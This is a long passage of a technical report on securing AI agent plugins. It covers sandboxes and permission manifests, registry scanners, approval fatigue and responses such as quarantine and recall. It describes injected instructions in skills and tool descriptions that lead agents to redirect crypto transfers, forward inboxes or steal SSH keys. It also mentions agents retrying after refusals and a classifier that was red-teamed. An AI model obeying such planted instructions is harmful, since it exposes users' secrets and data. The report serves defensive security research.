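The researchers' first security test closely resembles the theft by invoice-reader. They built a server that steals SSH keys and ran it in three configurations. Without a sandbox, it read a key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With file access restricted, it could not read the key.

They then tested AgentBox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight completely and some forms of a ninth, which combined several attacks. Two of the eight were altered map and weather servers that secretly switched to a different web address. The firewall blocked them because the new address was not on the list.

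The other five attacks stayed within the permissions or did not use system resources. In one, a server that reports the time had a tool description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The time server accessed only what it was allowed to, and the transfer went through a permitted tool. In another, an attacker could insert database commands into a server that legitimately needed the database. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent this kind of misuse.

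Starting a server in the container took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer than starting it normally, not counting the time to download and install the package. Once the server was running, common operations took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. A single exchange with a language model takes far longer than that, so speed is not a good reason to leave MCP servers unconfined.

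### SkillGuard

Unlike AgentBound, SkillGuard, by Pan and colleagues, covers skills whose instructions the agent carries out with its own tools. It uses hooks that agents such as Claude Code already run before each tool call, so it needs no changes to the agent.

In SkillGuard, each entry in a skill's JSON manifest names a capability, such as reading a file or posting to the web, and one of three effects: allow, confirm or deny. An entry can also have a priority, for resolving conflicts, and constraints such as a path or a forbidden command pattern. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's entries to the session's policy, alongside the workspace's defaults and any approvals from the user. It translates each later tool call into a capability, looks for a matching entry, and blocks the call if there is none. For a "confirm" entry, the user can allow the action once, allow it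 for the session or deny it. An approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving access to one folder does not grant access to others.

SkillGuard only partly solves attribution. It records which skill contributed each entry in the session's combined permission list, but it checks calls against the whole list, so a malicious skill could presumably use a permission that another loaded skill had declared.

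Shell commands need a further check, since one command can read files, install software and contact a server. Once the policy permits a command, SkillGuard has a small read-only agent inspect it, along with any workspace scripts it refers to, and infer which capabilities they need. SkillGuard then checks each inferred capability against the policy, and it blocks the command if the analysis fails. In the paper's example, someone has altered a skill for editing Word documents so that it calls a script named `file_backup.py`, which uploads the document to an attacker. SkillGuard blocks the command because the skill never declared that it posts to the web.

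SkillGuard could not, however, stop release 2.3 from posting the keys to the web, because invoice-reader has good reason to declare web posting and SkillGuard's manifest cannot yet limit posting to one domain. SkillGuard would have to stop the script from reading the keys, which falls under a separate capability for secrets. This would work only if the inspecting agent noticed what the script reads, and a publisher could make that harder by having the script assemble the path as it runs.

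#### Coverage, attacks and cost

To test the vocabulary, Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 skills, 20 from each of a marketplace's 63 categories. The text of 784 skills told the agent to act on a specific resource. The researchers found 1,408 such resources, and the vocabulary had a term for all but one (99.93%). The test shows that the vocabulary is nearly complete for what skills openly ask for. It does not measure what bundled scripts do that the text doesn't mention, or whether the terms are precise enough to distinguish proper use from theft.

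The attack tests used 50 skills from a public benchmark, each with a safe version and two malicious ones. The harmful instruction looks like a plausible part of the work in the "contextual" version and is blunt in the "obvious" version. Three agents ran each version with and without SkillGuard, and a language model judged the results.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Obvious attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
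|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on running time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, and its runs became 43% shorter. Codex made new plans and took almost twice as long.

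The researchers call the effect on legitimate tasks slight. That is fair for the total but not for Codex, whose completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. They suggest that the manifests lacked permissions Codex needed. They measured completion while the contextual attacks were present, so the figures do not measure SkillGuard's effect on an ordinary session with a harmless skill.

#### Why about a fifth of the attacks still succeeded

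With SkillGuard running, 58 of the 300 attacks succeeded, 45 of them on Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI also carried out most of the attacks without SkillGuard. A permission system stops only the actions that break its rules, so how readily the model follows harmful instructions still matters a great deal. The test used small models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the totals may not apply to current agents.

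Pan and colleagues found that the attacks that weren't blocked typically used permissions the skill had properly declared. One altered email skill contained an instruction for the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding needs the same permissions as ordinary sending. Another attack used an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only permission to edit it.

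The researchers propose limits on domains and web addresses, which would stop release 2.3 from contacting its other server. These limits would not stop the forwarding, because the messages go through the email service that the skill is supposed to use. Stopping the forwarding would require a limit on recipients, like the one in *RuntimeTickets*. No access rule would catch the altered document, because the harm is in its wording.

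In the test, the researchers approved every confirmation automatically, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. They also wrote the manifests themselves, from the safe version of each skill, so the test covers an attacker who tampers with a skill after review but not a malicious publisher who also writes the manifest.

### Docker's MCP policy

Docker's MCP gateway shows what administrators can enforce today. They write rules in a policy language called Cedar, and the gateway applies them when a developer registers a server and again when an agent uses one. Docker's *MCP policy reference* says that the gateway blocks a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and that a matching `forbid` rule overrides any permit. If invoice-reader ran as an MCP server, an administrator could write:

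```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"invoice-reader" &&
  resource.name == "read_invoice" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has path &&
  context.args.path like "/home/ana/invoices/*"
};
```

The rule permits one tool on one server, for paths that begin with the invoices folder. However, it compares text without looking up the file. The asterisk stands for any characters, so the rule also matches a request for `/home/ana/invoices/../.ssh/id_ed25519`, which leads to an SSH key. The server would have to reject such paths itself.

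A more basic limit is that the rule controls only the agent's requests to the server, not the server's own actions. Docker's gateway runs local servers directly on the user's machine, outside the virtual machine that confines the agent, so release 2.3 could read the SSH keys while answering a permitted request for an invoice. Administrators can bar developers from registering any local servers, which is probably the better rule for untrusted publishers.

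Docker documents several other limits that could catch out an administrator:

- A rule that matches only a tool's name applies to every server that has a tool with that name.
- If a `forbid` rule depends on an argument that is missing from the call, the rule does not match and blocks nothing. A `permit` rule with the same condition fails safely.
- Lists of tools can include ones that the policy will refuse when the agent calls them.
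- Rules can refer to a tool's annotations, but these remain advisory.

Developers choose the name under which they register a server, so Docker's *MCP access policies* recommends matching both the name and the server's address at registration. This prevents anyone from registering a different server under an approved name. The page also warns that the gateway permits all MCP activity if MCP policy is not active for a user. Administrators should therefore confirm that their rules apply to everyone.

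Docker's policy can also require confirmation for a call. The gateway sends a question to the program that made the request, and if the answer is yes, it checks the request again to make sure nothing has changed. The question includes the administrator's reason but not the call's arguments, so a user would see that invoice-reader is trying to read a file but not which one. An autonomous program can also answer the question itself. Docker advises administrators to use `forbid` for anything that must never happen.

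### Approval prompts and automatic refusal

Asking the user is useful because the user may know that an unusual access is legitimate, but it works only if people read the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

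An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

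The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than developers at a real company, who might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces prompts. But even if real developers refused several times as often, many dangerous commands would get through. The result also makes it seem less likely that attentive users would have improved SkillGuard's figures by much.

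Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier model review tool calls and block those that seem harmful. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions went on. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with examples designed to defeat it, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Auto mode judges whether an action looks dangerous and fits the user's intent, without checking the plugin's declaration. It might therefore block a harmful action that the declaration permits, such as forwarding an entire inbox, but it can also let through an undeclared action that looks harmless.

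Refusing every undeclared access requires no such judgement and does not depend on the user's attention. However, it breaks tasks when the declaration is incomplete, as Codex's results with SkillGuard suggest. A host can reduce this disruption by asking about a new server once, at installation or update, instead of during a task. People seem to think more carefully about larger, less frequent decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

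The evidence favours automatically refusing access to secrets or unlisted servers during a task, whatever the operator later decides to do about the plugin. The host also has to prevent the agent from working around the refusal. In SkillGuard's tests, Gemini CLI often retried after a denial. Claude Code in auto mode usually looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. By then the user has good reason to read the prompt, but it helps only if it lists what the agent has already tried.

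## Finding plugins that exceed their declarations across a registry

When a host refuses an access, it protects one user, while a registry's operator can examine a plugin on behalf of everyone who might install it. The operator can use three kinds of evidence: analysis of the plugin's files, test runs on an isolated machine, and reports of accesses that hosts refused on users' machines.

### Comparing the declaration with the files

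Static analysis examines a program without running it. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, use it to compare what a skill declares with what its code and instructions would do. Their method, BIV, translates both into a shared vocabulary of 29 capabilities. These cover network use, files, running programs, environment variables, encoding, credentials, and instructions that manipulate the agent. If D(s) is the set of capabilities that skill s declares and A(s) the set found in its code and instructions, BIV computes two differences:

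U(s) = A(s) \ D(s)  (present but undeclared)

O(s) = D(s) \ A(s)  (declared but unused)

A skill with anything in U(s) fails Ge's subset test if BIV has inferred A(s) correctly. BIV treats both structured fields and the prose in a skill's description as declarations, so a skill with no permission list can still declare web access if its description says that it uploads invoices.

A parser reads the structured fields and a language model reads the prose. For Python code, BIV traces data from a source, such as a file, to a destination, such as a network request, including through several functions. For JavaScript and shell scripts, it only matches known patterns, and it misses flows that start in one file and end in another. A language model also reads the instructions, and BIV discards any capability the model reports without a matching quotation from the skill. This check removed 5.7% of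 the model's claims.

Release 2.3 of invoice-reader declares file reading and web access. BIV treats reading sensitive files as a separate capability, so it should report the access to SSH keys as undeclared. It would not detect the second server, because it records that a skill makes web requests but not where they go. As with SkillGuard, a script that assembles the file path as it runs could hide the key theft.

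### Separating careless from hostile deviations

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills that they collected in early 2026 from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. They found 250,706 deviations, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one that a later clustering step could sort into a group. The share rises to 91.0% when the unsorted deviations are included.

A skill that declares web access but never uses it also deviates, so neither figure is the share of skills that overreach. Undeclared capabilities made up 135,187 of the deviations, or 54%.

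The researchers used 15 fixed rules to separate carelessness from hostility. They gave the cases that the rules did not resolve to a language model, which considered all of a skill's deviations together. They classified 81.1% of the 163,754 labeled deviations as developer oversight, including about 8,000 that the classifier labeled ambiguous, and 18.9% as hostile. Documentation errors were the largest group, at 38.2% of the total. Others came from leftover template code, helper functions and crash reporting.

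The researchers then sorted whole skills by how much review they need:

- 2,490 skills (5.0%) appeared to contain a multi-step attack, such as reading a password and then sending it out. They need a full security review.
- 8,389 (16.8%) had hostile or suspicious deviations that did not form a multi-step attack. They need a reviewer to consider the context.
- 28,940 (57.9%) only needed better documentation.

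The share of deviations that are hostile is much less certain than the total number of deviations. One rule labels an undeclared use of credentials as theft if the skill also makes outbound connections. A harmless skill that sends an API key to its own service without declaring it fits that rule, and BIV does not record the destination, which would show that the skill is harmless. Another rule labels every undeclared attempt to manipulate the agent as hijacking, which largely explains why 96% of the deviations in that category count as hostile.

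Two people checked 150 deviations by hand. Where both reached a definite answer, the evidence supported the claimed capability in 88% to 98% of cases. They did not check the intent labels. An operator can use those labels to decide what to review first, but they are weak grounds for accusing a publisher.

Wu and colleagues also tested BIV as a detector of malicious skills. A language model judged each skill, and fixed rules could overrule a verdict of "safe". On 906 skills, BIV caught 92.8% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 11 of the 502 harmless ones. However, the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves. BIV caught only 28 of the 44 real ones, but that was twice as many as the same model caught by reading the skills without BIV's evidence.

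One of the 28 was a presentation editor that declared only file access. A line in a 38-kilobyte script decoded hidden text and ran it as code that tried every 30 seconds to give an outside computer control of the machine. The language model classified the skill as safe. In one configuration, its output justified this by saying that the skill needed its decoding functions, but the rule against running encoded code overrode the classification.

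### Testing whether an action was necessary

Comparing a skill with its declaration cannot show whether a particular request needed a declared action. *SkillScope* gives the example of deep-work, a skill that tracks and charts work sessions. When a user asks for the last seven days of sessions, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and command history.

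SkillScope looks for such actions in four steps.

1. **Build a graph.** Each action in the instructions or code becomes a node that records the operation and its object, such as "send" and "report". Other nodes hold conditions. Edges record the order of actions, the flow of data, and the points where an instruction calls a script and receives its output. The graph can therefore connect a sentence in SKILL.md to a network request deep inside a script.
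2. **Pick out candidates.** A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps any that seem excessive or whose necessity depends on the request.
3. **Write test requests.** SkillScope follows the paths in the graph that lead to a candidate and turns each into a realistic user request, with sample files if the task needs them.
4. **Run the skill twice.** Both runs take place in an isolated environment. The first is normal, and the second has the candidate action removed or disabled.

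For request p and action a, SkillScope confirms excess privilege when

¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

Auth means the request authorises the action. Unnec means the second run keeps the essential steps and still achieves what the user asked for. A language model judges both conditions from the recorded runs. Auth matters because a useful action can still exceed what the user authorised.

The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them as having excessive actions. SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 excessive skills, a recall of 95.00%, and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its precision (the share of flagged skills that were excessive) was 94.06%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.53%, compared with 86.87% for the best of six existing scanners. Those scanners mainly look for malicious skills, so the comparison favours a tool built for this task. When the researchers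 replaced the paired runs with a model's judgement of the files alone, SkillScope's F1 score fell to 79.22%.

In a larger study, the researchers collected 68,312 usable skills from ClawHub and another marketplace. They found candidate actions in 8,328 skills and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. Of the confirmed cases, 5,541 involved the written instructions and 1,498 involved code, including 449 that involved both, so a scanner that read only code would have missed most of them.

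This 9.6% is compatible with BIV's 80%. BIV counts any mismatch with the declaration, including unused permissions and poor documentation, whereas SkillScope counts only actions that went beyond a test request when it ran the skill.

#### Constraining the excess actions

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the excessive action happens only when a request calls for it. When an instruction causes the action, SkillScope adds a condition to SKILL.md, such as that the agent may send a report to Telegram only if the user asks. When code causes it, SkillScope splits the script into separate parts and adds instructions for choosing between them. The language model interprets the condition because users can phrase the same request in many ways.

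Rewriting the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly flagged left 54 cases in which an action exceeded a request, down from 472 (an 88.56% reduction). The remaining cases were in 13 skills. All 249 legitimate test tasks still worked after rewriting, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the excessive actions instead. The rewritten skills gave similar reductions in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae.

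These conditions are weaker than a sandbox rule because the agent can overlook them, and the researchers found that it sometimes did when the surrounding instructions were complex. A rewritten skill is also a new release with a new digest, so the registry would have to review it again. Rewriting seems best suited to skills that honest publishers gave too much to do, since a registry has little reason to repair a plugin built to steal SSH keys.

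Test runs also take more resources than reading files. SkillScope used about 47,000 model tokens per skill in the labelled set, including the rewriting. It warns that its method of creating test data may be hard to extend to skills that log in to outside services. To test invoice-reader properly, a registry would need sample invoices, decoy SSH keys and probably a test account at the accounting service.

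### Reports from users' machines

A host that blocks an undeclared access attempt can report it to the registry. The report could contain the plugin's digest, the component responsible, the attempted action and a broad category for the resource, such as "SSH keys". It should leave out full file paths, which may contain names of people or clients.

Such reports could reveal behaviour that a registry's own tests never trigger. Suppose release 2.3 tried to steal keys on only 1% of machines, chosen at random. One test machine would have a 1% chance of seeing the theft. If 400 of the 40,000 installations enforced the declaration and sent reports, the chance that at least one of them would report it is

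1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The calculation works only if the hosts can attribute the access to invoice-reader, which is difficult when a skill acts through the agent's own tools. A lack of reports is little evidence that a plugin stays within its declared permissions, because a host that gives plugins the user's full access has no refusals to report. A competitor could also send false reports. The registry should therefore confirm a report by examining the release or reproducing the access.

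According to OpenClaw, signed-in ClawHub users can report a skill for undeclared credential or permission requirements, and the skill's owner can request a new scan after a mistaken flag. OpenClaw does not list refused access attempts among the inputs to its security audits.

### ClawHub's checks since ClawHavoc

ClawHub introduced its scanning after a wave of malware in early 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16 the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) raised the count of malicious skills to 824. Koi sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the original 341 skills and a technical analysis of the malware.

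The campaign's skills posed as useful tools, such as video summarisers and cryptocurrency trackers. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first. Windows users had to download and run a program from a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal, which installed software that steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys.

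A permission check on the plugin does not detect this attack if the user runs the command, because the malware then starts outside the agent, with the user's full access. A malicious invoice-reader could stay within both entries in its declaration and still infect the user by first asking them to install a "ledger helper". If the agent runs the command, the host can refuse it.

Some of the other six skills would have been easier to catch by comparing their declarations with their behaviour. One was presented as a weather tool but read OpenClaw's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address. Another contained a working market-search script with a command hidden around line 180 that opened remote access during ordinary searches.

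A publisher's record can also provide evidence. VirusTotal (2026), a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub account that consistently delivered malware. A registry that examined each skill separately would have missed that pattern.

#### Scanning with VirusTotal

In response, OpenClaw announced in February that VirusTotal was scanning every published skill. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet".

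Between February and May, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One had a malicious command at the start of a README file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding that made the file too large for many scanners. Another company had already exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Two others used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of those had passed ClawHub's audit. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

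#### Why the scanners disagreed

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on May 31. VirusTotal looked mainly for known malware. A static scanner searched for dangerous patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looked for excessive authority and misleading descriptions. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, then used a language model to reach a verdict on each skill from these results and other information about it.

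At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. ClawScan judged 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

The researchers, at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that a registry needs several kinds of scanner. Their figures support this, although ClawScan's verdicts are unconfirmed. A skill can also be judged "malicious" without attacking the person who installs it. One skill received that verdict because it openly promoted ways to evade websites' bot detection. "Suspicious" skills include honest ones, such as a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer that did not explain some of the ways it accepted commands.

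#### The checks in late 2026

As of November 25, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and a risk analysis by ClawScan as the three parts of a skill's audit. A.I.G looks for vulnerable patterns in the agent's instructions and cannot block a skill by itself. ClawScan reviews the instructions, files, declared permissions, and the other scanners' findings. It checks whether a skill's powers are disclosed and fit its stated purpose, so a powerful skill can pass if it meets both conditions.

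Users see one of four results (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious), or a notice that the audit is pending or has failed. A separate risk level shows how much damage the skill could do. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because the current version of A.I.G cannot inspect them.

In September, OpenClaw still listed VirusTotal as a fourth part of the audit. In May, VirusTotal had flagged many of the malicious skills, so its removal could leave a serious gap unless another malware scanner has taken over.

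In May, ClawHub stated that ClawScan does not run the skills it reviews. Koc and colleagues call sandbox testing the most accurate way to assess risk, but consider it expensive and hard to do for a whole registry. ClawHub's audit therefore mostly checks files and text, and it can miss behaviour that depends on what happens when the skill runs.

Anyone can run ClawScan on their own computer. Its July listing on pkg.go.dev describes a setting that matches ClawHub's production checks. A company can use it to examine private skills before installing them, but an attacker can also use it to test a malicious skill and revise it until it passes.

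### Plugins that become hostile later

A plugin can pass every check and become dangerous later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs had found on skills.sh, Vercel's registry. Attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names, waited until the copies had many installations, then added instructions to steal SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though Zenity could not say how many people that represented. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers had apparently reserved for later.

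A registry can catch this kind of change by scanning every release and comparing it with the previous one. If a video summariser starts reading SSH keys, the registry should review it, even if an earlier release passed. High download counts and a clean history are poor reasons to skip that review, because the attackers in this campaign waited until they had both.

Comparing releases does not reveal harmful content stored elsewhere. Unit 42 describes a financial-advice skill called money-radar that downloaded a list of products from its publisher's website each time someone used it. The skill told the agent to recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could edit the list to change the agent's advice on every installation without publishing a new release. The ClawHavoc attackers similarly put some of their commands on public text-sharing sites,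 where they could replace the commands without changing the skill.

Scanning the same files every day would not detect these changes. The scanner would have to download and examine the outside content again, and even then a publisher that recognised the scanner's address might send it harmless content. Refusing skills that fetch instructions or code after installation would be more reliable, but would also exclude some legitimate ones.

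Code can also delay harmful behaviour. An editor extension could stay dormant for 30 days after installation, and an MCP server could answer three calls normally before reading the SSH keys on the fourth. A test that makes three calls on the first day would pass both. The registry can set the test machine's clock forward, make more calls and repeat tests after publication, but it cannot try every trigger. A host that still enforces the declaration on the fourth call can block the access and report the attempt to the registry, whose test missed it.

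### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when few plugins are hostile. Suppose 500 of a registry's 50,000 plugins (1%) are hostile, and a scanner detects 95% of the hostile plugins but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 475 hostile plugins, miss 25, and flag 2,475 of the 49,500 harmless ones. Only 475 of its 2,950 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

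In general, if a fraction p of plugins is hostile, the scanner detects a fraction s of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, harmless plugins so outnumber hostile ones that even a low f produces many false alarms. BIV's results give a more realistic example. It detected 28 of 44 real malicious skills and wrongly flagged 11 of 502 harmless ones. The table applies those rates to the same registry, first with 1% of plugins hostile and then with 0.3%, the share ClawScan classified as malicious in May.

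| Scanner | Hostile plugins | Hostile ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 500 | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| BIV's measured rates | 500 | 318 | 1,085 | 23% |
| BIV's measured rates | 150 | 95 | 1,092 | 8% |

Nobody knows the true share of malicious plugins. Koi found about 12% in its first audit, BIV's classifier gave an estimate of 8.8% in early 2026, and ClawScan's figure was 0.3%. The figures differ partly because the registry changed between measurements and partly because each uses its own definition of malicious. An operator that blocked every flagged plugin could remove many legitimate ones.

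If a second scanner had the same accuracy as the invented one and made independent errors, running it on the 2,950 flagged plugins would leave about 451 hostile and 124 harmless ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real scanners don't fit these assumptions well. A registry that blocked only skills flagged by both VirusTotal and SkillSpector would have missed at least 192 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious, because VirusTotal and SkillSpector check for different things.

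A better check tests the specific suspicion that caused the alarm. If static analysis finds that a script may read SSH keys, the registry can run that script on a machine with decoy keys and see whether it opens them. SkillScope does something similar by repeating a task without the suspected action. Its researchers later checked 300 of the skills it had flagged in the larger study and estimated that 94% of such flags were correct.

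That estimate is surprisingly high. SkillScope wrongly flagged six of 100 harmless skills in the labelled set, and the same rate across the larger collection would have produced several thousand false alarms among its 6,590 results. The harmless skills in the labelled set may have been unusually difficult, or people who check only flagged skills may be too quick to agree with the tool. A registry should also give reviewers some skills that its scanner passed, without telling them which ones.

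Human reviewers will still have to decide many cases. At 15 minutes each, the 2,950 alarms in the example would take about 740 hours, so the order of review matters. Release 2.3 of invoice-reader should come near the front, because it has 40,000 installations and the suspected access involves login keys. A reviewer can also check it quickly by looking in the script for the path to the SSH folder and the address of the undeclared server.

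## Choosing a response: refuse, halt, quarantine or recall

Once a reviewer finds the path to the SSH folder in release 2.3, the operator has to decide what to do about 40,000 installations. The responses range from refusing one tool call to disabling the plugin on every machine that has it. A wider response protects more people from a hostile plugin but does more damage if the reviewer is wrong.

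### What each response stops and leaves behind

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves behind | Evidence it preserves | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | That access | A half-finished task, and a plugin that can try again | The attempted action, if the host logs it | Allow the call and repeat it |
| Suspend the plugin for the session | Further calls to the plugin in that session | Its text in the model's context, its running processes, other sessions | The session's transcript and the plugin's files | Re-enable the plugin |
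| End its processes | Running code and open connections | Scheduled jobs and anything else that can restart it | Files and logs, but not the contents of memory | Start it again |
| Quarantine the installation | New starts on that machine | Changes to the agent's memory, jobs stored outside the plugin's folder | The plugin's files and settings | Release the files |
| Revoke its credentials | Further use of those credentials | Copied data, and any other credentials the plugin stole | The online service's access logs | Issue new credentials and ask users to reconnect |
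| Recall it everywhere | New starts on every installation that receives the recall | All of the leftovers above, and machines that are offline | The files, if the recall disables copies instead of deleting them | Withdraw the recall, and reinstall any deleted copies |

None of these responses gets a stolen key back.

#### Refusing a call or suspending the plugin

Refusing a call can leave a task half done. Suppose invoice-reader has uploaded 12 of 20 invoices when it tries to open the SSH keys. The host refuses, and the script stops. The accounting service now has an incomplete batch, and a second attempt may enter the first 12 invoices twice. The host should therefore tell the user what it refused and what the plugin had already done.

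Microsoft's security software, Defender, can refuse tool calls by agents that companies build in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender blocks a suspicious call before it runs, notifies the user and raises an alert for administrators. If a company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, Defender still blocks the call but shows no alert in its portal, so the company lacks a record that could prompt it to check other machines.

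In November 2025, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Defender has one second to answer each call, and that the agent continues if no answer arrives in time. This keeps agents working when Defender is slow, but operators cannot assume that every call has been checked. Microsoft offers a similar check for coding agents on users' computers. It uses the agents' hooks, and whether it blocks anything depends on the mode an administrator chooses.

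Suspending the plugin takes away its tools for the rest of the session, but its text stays in the model's context, and the agent may keep following it. Starting a new session clears the context, but some agents keep notes that they load in later sessions, and a plugin can get the agent to write an instruction into them. An operator should save the transcript, then check what has changed in those notes since the plugin was installed.

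#### Ending processes and quarantining the installation

A plugin's processes can keep running after the agent exits. VirusTotal (2026) analysed a skill called better-polymarket that opened a remote shell, which let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The skill started the shell in the background and detached it from the session, so a host that only closed its own session would leave it running. Running each plugin in its own container makes its processes easier to stop, because stopping the container stops everything inside it.

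Ending a process also destroys whatever it held in memory, such as the address of the attacker's server or a decrypted copy of its code. If an attacker may be connected, the operator can cut the machine's network access, then record the running processes and their memory before ending them.

Quarantine prevents the plugin from starting again and keeps its files for examination, but it doesn't remove anything the plugin has set up elsewhere. Unit 42 found malicious "auto-updater" skills that registered scheduled jobs on the user's computer, which kept the attackers' connection alive even after the user removed the skill. An operator who quarantines invoice-reader should therefore also look for scheduled jobs, startup entries and programs added since it was installed.

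Copilot Studio lets administrators quarantine whole agents through an API (an interface for other software), which they can also use to check an agent's status and lift the quarantine. Microsoft explains that users and makers can still see a quarantined agent but cannot interact with it. If a company's agent used invoice-reader alongside four other tools, quarantining the agent would stop all five from working in that agent.

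For older bots called Classic Chatbots, the same API returns the standard success code but leaves the bot available. It is therefore sensible to try using an agent after quarantining it.

#### Revoking credentials

A connector leaves the host no local process to end, but the online service can cut it off by revoking its access tokens. Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, did this in August 2025 after detecting unusual activity through Drift, an app made by Salesloft. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) records how the response widened:

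- By August 26, Salesloft and Salesforce had invalidated Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace.
- On August 28, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection and then, about 15 hours later, every Salesloft integration.
- On September 7, it restored all of them except Drift, after the security company Mandiant had independently validated Salesloft's repairs.

Revocation stops new requests but does not recover data already taken. On November 20, 2025, Salesforce revoked the tokens of apps published by Gainsight, which makes customer-management software. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, dates the unauthorised access to between October 23 and November 19, so the data had been exposed for almost four weeks before the tokens were revoked.

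Undoing the revocation also took weeks. According to Gainsight's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), Salesforce reapproved Gainsight's main apps on December 10, and customers then had to reauthorise them. Salesforce approved the last of the required packages on January 7. HubSpot removed Gainsight's app from its marketplace as a precaution, although Gainsight reported no suspicious activity there.

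A company can also disable the identity an agent uses to sign in. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how administrators can disable one agent, disable the blueprint that several agents share, or apply a policy that blocks all agents in the organisation. Microsoft warns that other products may fail quietly as a result, and that teams may switch to ordinary application identities, which make agents harder to spot.

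Disabling an identity is easier to reverse than deleting it. Microsoft keeps deleted identities for 30 days, but deleting a blueprint also triggers a background task that deletes all its agents' identities, sometimes days later. After that task has run, an administrator has to restore each identity individually.

If release 2.3 has a token for api.ledger.example, revoking the token protects the user's accounting data but doesn't disable the stolen SSH keys. Those keys belong to the users, so each user has to create a new key and remove the old one from every server that accepts it. They should do this after the host has disabled the plugin, or release 2.3 can steal the new key too.

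#### Recalling the plugin

A recall extends the quarantine to machines whose owners have not heard about the problem. Of these responses, only a recall can protect most of the 40,000 installations, because few of them belong to the operator who found the theft. A recall can delete the plugin's files, but this can also remove evidence and the user's settings. Disabling the plugin keeps both, provided that nothing on the machine can switch it back on.

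### Sorting the cause

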